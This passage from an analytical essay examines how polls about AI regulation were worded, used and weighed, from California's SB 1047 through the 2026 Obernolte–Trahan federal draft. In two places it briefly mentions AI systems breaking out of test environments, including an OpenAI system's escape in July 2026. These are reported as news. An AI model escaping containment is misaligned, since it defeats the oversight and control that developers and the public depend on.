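The wording of a joint poll depends on which critic helps write it, though. Ball cared about open-source software and the concentration of power, while the Chamber cared about jobs, fines and companies leaving. AIPI's July question had included a warning that companies might leave California. The opening question of the joint poll, which replaced it, left the warning out and so was more favorable to the bill in that respect. A critic chosen by the Chamber would surely have insisted on including it. Ball also helped only with the wording. AIPI conducted the poll over web panels and wrote the release.

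AIPI's release spends several paragraphs on Ball's career but doesn't quote him on the result. The closest he comes to interpreting it is in an essay he wrote after the veto, which the blog Astral Codex Ten quotes at length. Ball feared that the bill's supporters would now ally with unions and other groups hostile to AI, which he thought might be the easiest course "given public sentiment about AI". So he seems to have accepted that the public favored restriction. But he wrote that the actors who had campaigned for SB 1047 knew little about catastrophic risk and would back anything that "hurts AI".

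If Ball's description of the actors also fits many ordinary voters, the 62 percent reflects sincere answers to a vaguer question than the poll asked. Astral Codex Ten, whose account relied on anonymous supporters of the bill, drew the opposite conclusion and named "The Average Californian" as the bill's most important supporter.

### Anthropic's amendments and non-attitudes

AIPI made its boldest claim in early August, based on a poll about changes to the bill that Anthropic, a leading AI company, had requested. AIPI gave voters arguments on both sides, then asked about several of the changes.

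| Disputed point | For the stricter version | For the looser version |
|---|---|---|
| Enforce safety standards before harm occurs, or hold companies liable only afterwards | 69% | 17% |
| Protect whistleblowers broadly, including contractors, or protect only direct employees in narrower cases | 69% | 17% |
| Keep the Frontier Model Division or remove it | 56% | 16% |
| Forbid companies to black out parts of their published safety plans, or allow it | 51% | 25% |

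AIPI concluded that voters rejected the company's proposals. Colson spoke of an "undeniable public mandate" for the version of the bill without tech companies' changes.

Most Californians probably had no view on the Frontier Model Division before AIPI asked about it. A month earlier, 34 percent had been unsure even whether they supported creating it. Many of the 56 percent who now wanted to keep it presumably thought that a body overseeing AI safety sounded useful, much as Schuman and Presser's respondents had guessed at the purpose of the Monetary Control Act. Such answers reflect real attitudes. People prefer preventing a disaster to suing over it, and they distrust companies that hide things. But the legislators had to decide narrower questions, such as whether penalties before any harm would make developers safer or just more bureaucratic, and a preference for prevention doesn't answer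 those.

The July toplines show how loosely people held their views. After reading the arguments, 59 percent supported the bill. Later in the same questionnaire, only 47 percent wanted their representatives to vote for it, and 38 percent were not sure. At least 12 percent of respondents had therefore supported the bill but did not go on to say that their representatives should vote for it. AIPI then asked whether the bill was too aggressive, just right or not aggressive enough. The three answers added up to 99 percent, with 60 percent choosing "just right", so nearly everyone who was unsure about the vote still rated the bill's strictness. AIPI's July release did not include the results of the voting question or the strictness question.

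The best evidence on this point came after the bill was amended. Bustamante (2024) records that Wiener amended it on 15 August in response to advice from industry and removed the Frontier Model Division. The final text also tied the main fines to actual harm or an imminent threat, let companies redact trade secrets in their published plans, and kept the broad protection for whistleblowers. On three of the four points in the table, the bill had therefore moved at least part of the way towards the version that voters had supposedly rejected. Shortly before the Assembly vote on 28 August, AIPI reported 70 percent support for the bill, 5 points more than before.

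Voters had not changed their minds about the division. AIPI's new poll introduced the bill in the same words as its July poll, and those words mentioned none of the disputed provisions. The question measured support for safety tests plus liability for catastrophe, a description that fitted the bill equally well before and after the amendments. The result is quite good evidence of public support for that general idea, but it could not show whether voters preferred one draft to another.

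Even if Colson and Ball had agreed on a fair question about the Frontier Model Division, it would still have gone to people who had never heard of the division. Asking first whether respondents knew of the bill would have helped. Neither AIPI's July toplines nor the Chamber's published toplines include that question, although Bold Decision did ask how much people had heard about AI in general.

The more ambitious remedy is to let people learn about a proposal before they judge it, as Maryland's Program for Public Consultation does with its briefings. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports that in October 2025, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado deliberated on the proposals in Colorado's AI law, and the organisers compared them with control groups. This can show what people think after serious discussion, and whether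 discussion changed their minds. However, it is expensive, and the groups are small; with 52 people, the margin of error is about 14 points. The participants have also studied the proposals, so their views may differ from those of the wider public that legislators face.

### The Blue Rose dispute of 2026

The argument resurfaced in March 2026 with the sides reversed. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank friendly to the technology industry, attacked a pollster critical of the industry, David Shor's firm Blue Rose Research. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* called the firm's report *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) a Democratic messaging document built on leading questions and false choices.

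ITIF's main evidence was a question about what the government should prioritize as AI spreads. One option was to help workers who lose their jobs to AI get new jobs and basic benefits such as health care, even if that limits what tech companies can earn. The other was to give those companies incentives to keep innovating "so that America outcompetes the rest of the world", even if they profit while eliminating American jobs. Fifty-eight percent chose helping workers, 20 percent chose the incentives and 22 percent were not sure.

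ITIF was right that this is a false choice, since a government can support displaced workers and encourage innovation at once. Few respondents would want to endorse "profit while eliminating jobs." But when ITIF quoted the question, it replaced the words about outcompeting the world with an ellipsis. Those words were the best argument on the industry's side, and a reader who saw only ITIF's version would think the question contained none. Gizmodo, which took the result as proof that the industry's economic promises had failed to convince people, printed the words that ITIF left out.

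Some of ITIF's other charges don't match the report. It accused Blue Rose of telling respondents that the economy was rigged and then presenting 64 percent agreement as a finding. The 64 percent came from a December 2025 question that also offered the opposite view, that America is mostly fair and hard work pays, which 26 percent chose. The questions about AI and workers came from a separate survey three months later. The line about elites using new technology to "stack the deck" appears in Blue Rose's summary for readers but not in any question it published, though its slides don't show the full questionnaires.

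ITIF also complained that Blue Rose had played down an even split on AI's future development, with 44 percent optimistic and 41 percent pessimistic, in favor of the 69 percent who thought an AI smarter than humans would be mostly harmful. Both results appear on the same slide. The slide also shows that 18 percent were optimistic about AI's long-term impact on society and 39 percent were pessimistic. ITIF did not mention this result and called the more favorable 44 to 41 split "actual public sentiment".

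ITIF's criticism of the report's last slide was stronger. The slide summarised how much each of more than a thousand videos raised support for Democrats in tests, and it reproduced a script claiming that AI is "projected to eliminate 75% of our jobs" within five years. ITIF said that the figure had no credible basis, and the slide cites no source for it. This was a message test, and nothing suggests that the people who answered the policy questions had watched the video first. Still, Blue Rose told readers that "the mandate from voters is clear" and then showed which claims win votes for one party, so it can't expect them to treat the two as separate exercises. The same month, Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), produced with the campaign group America Is All In, reused the question about a rigged America.

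ITIF had interests too. It objected to "anti-business, populist propaganda", argued that technology lowers prices by replacing some jobs, and ended by recommending its own programme for displaced workers. That programme is closer to the answer chosen by Blue Rose's 58 percent than the tone of the dispute suggests. Both ITIF and, apparently, most Americans want better help for people who lose their jobs to technology. The two organisations disagree about whether companies should earn less to pay for it, and respondents to Blue Rose's question could not choose the help without also accepting lower company earnings.

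## How much weight voters and lawmakers gave the issue

Colson claimed a public mandate for the strict version of SB 1047, and Blue Rose claimed one for protecting workers from AI. Politicians tend to hear "mandate" as a warning that voters may punish anyone who ignores it. Whether voters would do so over AI depends on how much it matters to them compared with the other issues they vote on, which a question about AI alone can't measure.

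### What voters worry about unprompted

Gallup regularly asks Americans an open-ended question, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" (Gallup 2026, July results). In 2023, AI was the top issue for less than 1 percent of people, according to AI Impacts.

Rethink Priorities measured salience differently in April 2023, by asking how much people worried in their daily lives about AI's negative effects on themselves and society. An estimated 72 percent worried only a little or not at all, and fewer than 10 percent worried a lot. That same month, 46 percent told YouGov they were concerned that AI would end the human race. Rethink Priorities warned that such figures may lead readers to imagine that the public has strong feelings about the issue, which its own result did not support. It also found that daily worry was more closely correlated with expecting AI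 to do more harm than good than with expecting extinction. This may be because losing a job is easier to picture than extinction, and people may feel that they can do something about it.

Rethink Priorities had no data on how much people worried about other issues, so its 72 percent figure could not show that AI ranked low. A 2023 Fox News poll compared sixteen concerns, and AI ranked thirteenth, although more than half of the voters were extremely or very concerned about it.

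Gallup's figure has hardly moved since. Its *Most Important Problem* tables have no separate line for AI. The share of respondents naming the nearest category, the advancement of computers and technology, rounded to zero from May to July 2026 and to 1 percent in August and September. A rise from 0.4 to 0.5 percent could produce that change, so it isn't good evidence that the summer's news about AI systems breaking out of their test environments had an effect.

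More people express concern when pollsters ask about AI directly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reported that 64 percent held that view in an October poll by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago. A person who is troubled by AI but struggling with her rent will probably mention the rent in answer to Gallup's question. A low score therefore means that AI ranks below other issues when they compete for attention, as they do in an election, not that people are indifferent to it. Shortly before the November 2026 midterms, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reported that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran led voters' priorities.

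Personal worry about technology has grown, though. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026), another Gallup report, found that 27 percent of workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year. This is about as close as recent polling comes to Rethink Priorities' question on daily life. But Gallup asked only workers, asked about only one kind of harm, and named that harm in the question.

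### Tolerance and latent opinion

A large majority can matter very little if few of its members base their vote on the issue. Suppose that 60 percent of voters favour an AI law and 25 percent oppose it, but only 2 percent of supporters would change their vote over it, compared with 10 percent of opponents. A politician who backs the law would gain 1.2 percent of the electorate and lose 2.5 percent, so she has reason to oppose it despite its 35-point lead in the polls.

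Voters like these would put up with either the law or its absence, so "tolerance" describes their position better than "acceptance". In securitization theory, moral support is supposed to make exceptional measures defensible, but people who won't give up anything for a measure don't defend it very well.

AIPI argued in its launch release, *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI*, that politicians had an incentive to support slowing AI because a strong majority of voters wanted it. But it also conceded that AI had low salience, which undercuts this argument because the incentive is weak if voters aren't thinking about AI.

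AIPI could answer that politicians consider how voters may react later. In 1961 the political scientist V. O. Key argued that officials pay attention to latent opinion, the opinion that would appear if events or an opponent's campaign stirred people up. A legislator may worry less about what voters think of AI today than about how her vote will look after a disaster. On this view, even a majority with no strong feelings limits what officials dare to do, and a poll shows them those limits early.

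Key's argument seems to apply to AI to some extent, judging by the reaction to data centres, the large buildings that house AI hardware. They were an obscure subject until companies began building them near people's homes. WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026) reported that nearly three quarters of voters in a Quinnipiac poll opposed having one in their community, including 55 percent of Republicans and 85 percent of Democrats. In WAMC's *Mass. officials, pollster weigh how AI regulations will shape midterms* (2026), the Massachusetts state senator Paul Mark described calls from constituents who wanted a moratorium on data centres. Such calls are better evidence of salience than survey answers because calling a senator takes some effort.

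However, the callers were not asking for what AIPI wanted. Quinnipiac's Tim Malloy said people's immediate concerns were the environment, noise and energy. Even this more active opposition lost in Massachusetts, where an amendment for a moratorium of perhaps two years failed. Mark said legislators also worried about scaring off investment.

In the same Quinnipiac poll, nearly three quarters of voters said they would be more likely to support a candidate who favoured stricter AI guardrails. As Malloy described the question, it set a candidate who wanted guardrails and a slower pace against one who was "more go, go, go", with no other differences between them. Real candidates also have parties and views on abortion and taxes, so the result shows which position on AI is safer to hold but gives little evidence of how many votes it would win.

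### Whether legislators learn from polls

Campaigners publish polls largely for legislators, the audience that can give formal consent. Experiments on whether legislators take notice of polls have had mixed results.

Daniel Butler and David Nickerson's *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (2011) reports the best-known experiment on this question. Before a special session in New Mexico in the summer of 2008, they surveyed 10,690 residents about the governor's spending proposals. They then gave a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than their colleagues to vote in line with local opinion.

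This is encouraging for campaigners. AI is a new issue, so legislators may know little about local opinion on it and could learn from a poll. But the legislators in New Mexico received results for their own districts on a proposal they were about to vote on. A national poll about whether AI "could" cause a catastrophe is far less informative for a legislator.

Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter later invited 2,346 American legislators to consult an online summary of their constituents' opinions, and only 11 percent opened it. Those who did were no better at judging what their constituents thought.

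Academics supplied the figures in both experiments, so neither shows whether legislators discount polls from groups that want something from them. They have good reason to, because a legislator who knows how clients can shape a poll would assume that an advocate's figure is the most flattering one available. Wiener's public attack on the Chamber of Commerce's poll is weak evidence that legislators discount such polls, since he wrote SB 1047 and was unlikely to welcome the result however the Chamber had worded its questions.

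Some evidence suggests that groups shape what legislative offices believe about voters. Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes surveyed senior congressional staff and found that they often misjudged their constituents' opinions. The errors were more lopsided among staff who relied more on conservative and business groups for policy information. Offices may choose groups that already share their view of the district, so the finding doesn't prove that the groups caused the errors. It does suggest that staff don't simply ignore what interested parties tell them.

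### Polls put in front of lawmakers

Campaigners have used these polls much more visibly than lawmakers have. AIPI planned from the start to use polling to establish itself as an expert on AI policy and so build relationships with lawmakers. In its launch release, it named senators and representatives whose proposals it meant to analyse. The Chamber and Economic Security Project Action both released poll results while a decision on SB 1047 was pending.

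AI companies sponsor polls too. *Most Mass. voters support proposed AI regulations* (Adame, 2026) reports on a poll by the firm MassINC that Anthropic sponsored. The poll came out in July 2026, while Massachusetts legislators were debating AI rules. Three quarters of the state's voters wanted a commission to consider AI regulation and safety. Creating a commission is one of the mildest steps a legislature can take, so the result is little evidence of which rules voters would support.

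These cases all show that groups tried to use polls. A lawmaker who quotes a poll in a hearing or speech has used it too, but it may not have influenced her, because she may already have held the position it supports. Showing influence requires evidence that a lawmaker changed position because she saw the figures. Butler and Nickerson could show this because they had a comparison group. The AI polls have no such group, because nobody randomly chose which members of Congress would see them.

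Polls also usually reach lawmakers alongside other pressure. In June 2026, Orlando Advocate's *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* described a letter from more than 130 organisations, including a large union, against a federal bill that would override some state AI laws. In the quoted passages, the groups argue that states are the only authorities protecting the public from AI's harms, and they cite no opinion figures. Blumer would have expected legislators to give more weight to the union than to a poll result.

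### The California veto and the Senate's 99 to 1 vote

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, although 62 percent of voters supported it in the poll that a critic had helped to word. The following July, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ban on state AI laws. In an advocacy group's poll, 59 percent of voters had opposed the ban. Majorities of about the same size lost in the first case and won in the second, so something besides the polls must have decided at least one of these outcomes.

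#### Newsom's reasons

In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest models. He wrote that smaller ones might be just as dangerous and that the law could give the public a false sense of security. So he accepted, at least in the message, that AI posed a risk but rejected the proposed response, as Roe had said an audience might.

He also had reasons that he may not have wanted to stress. Many of the leading AI companies are based in California, and much of the industry opposed the bill, as did the Chamber and prominent members of his own party such as Nancy Pelosi. These opponents were organised and knew exactly what they wanted, unlike most of the bill's supporters in the general public. He could not run for governor again, and AIPI's July poll had found a third of Californians unsure whether he should sign, which made it unlikely that many would hold a veto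 against him.

Despite the veto, the issue received some formal support. Both houses of the legislature had passed the bill, and in September 2025 Newsom signed a narrower law, also by Wiener, that requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The 2024 polls may have helped keep the issue under discussion until then, but so may the legislature's vote, another year of AI progress and the expert advice Newsom had commissioned.

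#### The ban on state laws

The Senate vote concerned a provision in President Trump's tax and spending bill. *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, 2025) describes the provision as a ten-year moratorium under which states that regulated AI would have lost access to $500 million in federal money for broadband and AI infrastructure. The House had narrowly passed the bill with the moratorium included on 22 May 2025.

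A week later, Common Sense Media, which campaigns for children's safety online, published a survey of 1,022 voters conducted with the polling firm Echelon Insights. In its release, *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025), the group called on senators to remove the provision. The timing was unusually good for an advocacy-commissioned poll, since the House had already acted and the Senate had not.

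The poll's results varied with how much argument each question contained. Eighty-one percent agreed that AI was exciting but risky and that "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade". Seventy percent said that Congress should not prohibit state regulation because this could roll back protections for children. The plainest question, whether to include the ban in the budget bill, produced the smallest majority, with 59 percent opposed. Republicans opposed including it by 50 to 31 percent, with about a fifth taking no side.

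An independent poll is consistent with this. In April 2025, before the fight over the ban, Eichen and colleagues found that 58 percent of Americans and 54 percent of Republicans agreed that the government should strictly regulate AI. They did not ask whether states or Congress should regulate it.

Senators had other reasons to drop the ban. State attorneys general, state legislators and 17 Republican governors had publicly opposed it, so a Republican senator whose own governor objected had reason to oppose it whatever the polls showed. Common Sense Media had also led 77 organisations in lobbying congressional leaders. Its chief executive argued that the provision was not a budget matter, a procedural objection that senators could share without holding any view on AI.

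The margin also exaggerates how strongly senators felt. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, had negotiated a shorter ban with Ted Cruz, its main champion, and then withdrew her support. Without the compromise, the ban was going to fail, and Cruz himself voted to remove it. Eichen and colleagues allowed for this, writing that lawmakers had ended up in line with the public "whatever motivated" them.

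The vote also did not amount to formal acceptance that AI might cause a catastrophe, since it created no rule for AI developers and left states as free as before to make their own. Common Sense Media's poll had focused on children, and 93 percent of respondents were concerned about children's exposure to sexualised AI content. A senator who followed that poll would have been protecting children and states' rights.

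Even that protection did not last long. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order telling the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funds from states with AI laws it considered onerous. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported that attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia objected and that the administration's effort had stalled in the courts by June 2026.

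In California, the majority in the polls wanted the state to impose new duties on companies that opposed them. In the Senate case, the majority wanted states to keep powers they already had, and state officials were also fighting to keep those powers. This difference may matter more than the polls, and blocking a change is usually easier than making one. Two cases can't establish a rule, but they fit the idea that a majority that gives an issue little weight wins when powerful people already want the same thing.

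### Polls aimed at Obernolte and Trahan

In 2026 another group, the Tech Oversight Project, commissioned a poll of likely voters in the districts of Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The two legislators were negotiating a federal AI bill that would override some state laws. The group, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, hired the firm Public Policy Polling to run the survey.

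Tech Oversight Project was open about its purpose. In *Obernolte’s Constituents Oppose Congressman’s Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026), its director called Obernolte "the Big Tech industry's favorite person on Capitol Hill". In *Trahan’s Constituents Oppose Congresswoman’s Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026), she said she hoped Trahan would leave the negotiations. The group released both sets of results again in *Obernolte and Trahan’s Constituents Oppose Their Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026) on 4 June, the day the two legislators published their draft.

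| Result | Obernolte's district | Trahan's district |
|---|---|---|
| Likely voters interviewed in May 2026 | 866 | 637 |
| Oppose weakening laws on catastrophic AI risk | 56% | 63% |
| Less likely to support a candidate who would weaken them | 43% | 58% |
| Oppose weakening state chatbot laws | 58% | 71% |
| Less likely to support a candidate who would weaken those | 53% | 66% |

District results on a pending bill are the kind of information that changed votes in New Mexico, and the questions about candidates are at least an attempt to measure salience. In Obernolte's district, the share of voters who opposed weakening the catastrophic-risk laws was 13 points higher than the share who said they would hold it against a candidate, so at least that share disliked the idea but did not say it would affect their vote. "Less likely" answers also may not represent lost votes, since a Democrat who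 would never vote for Obernolte can give one.

The wording probably helped the group. If the questions used the verbs in its releases, "weaken" and "water down", they were push questions, because few people favour weakening a protection. One Massachusetts item concerned Trahan's support for policies backed by the "same Big Tech executives funding President Trump's ballroom and campaign". It was the most loaded item, yet only 51 percent had serious concerns, the lowest figure in her district.

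The 71 percent in the Massachusetts chatbot result seem to have been defending laws that the state had not passed. WAMC reported in September 2026 that Massachusetts had no AI regulations apart from a law against using AI for harassment. The questionnaire may have described proposals that the release then presented as laws. If not, these voters took sides on laws that did not exist, as people in Cincinnati did with the fictitious Public Affairs Act.

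Respondents in the two districts also could not have judged the draft itself, which appeared about two weeks after the last interview, and they were in no position to settle the legal dispute over its scope. Hendrix (2026) explains in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that the draft would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years but let states keep regulating how people deploy and use them. Trahan says laws on chatbots would mostly survive. The Tech Oversight Project had already argued that companies would stretch the word "development" to cover chatbots and child safety too.

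Besides overriding state protections, the draft would require large developers to publish safety plans and hire independent auditors every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation. A voter who opposes weakening California's law might still accept it in exchange for these requirements, but the reported results don't cover that question. The draft also had critics unconnected to the poll. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) noted that a safety group thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

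An academic survey shows that the draft's sponsors could easily have claimed public support too. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation polled Colorado's closely contested 8th District in 2026. According to Colorado Politics' *New survey finds Colorado voters in the 8th Congressional District* (2026), 80 percent of Democrats and 84 percent of Republicans favoured a new federal agency for AI, and the same shares wanted AI programs to pass a government-designed test before release. But support for federal rules doesn't imply support for overriding state ones. In Common Sense Media's poll, 73 percent had wanted both the federal and state governments to regulate AI.

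Obernolte and Trahan made their case for the draft without arguing over the district figures. Broadband Breakfast's *Obernolte* (2026) reports that Obernolte had said in February that a bipartisan AI law would show the public that Congress was "on the job". In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026), he presented the draft as a way to protect Americans and promote innovation. When Hendrix asked Trahan about overriding state laws, she said she took the criticism seriously and addressed her answer to researchers, advocates and civil society groups. She said she would accept such a provision only alongside the strongest possible federal standard. She also said she had insisted throughout the negotiations that states keep their power over deployment, and if that is true, the May poll didn't produce her position.

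Neither of them withdrew, and in July they introduced the Frontier Act, according to the Los Angeles Times column *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026). The column described the bill as the strongest federal regulation of the industry yet proposed, and attributed the political opening to the AI companies' accidents, including the escape of an OpenAI system that same month.
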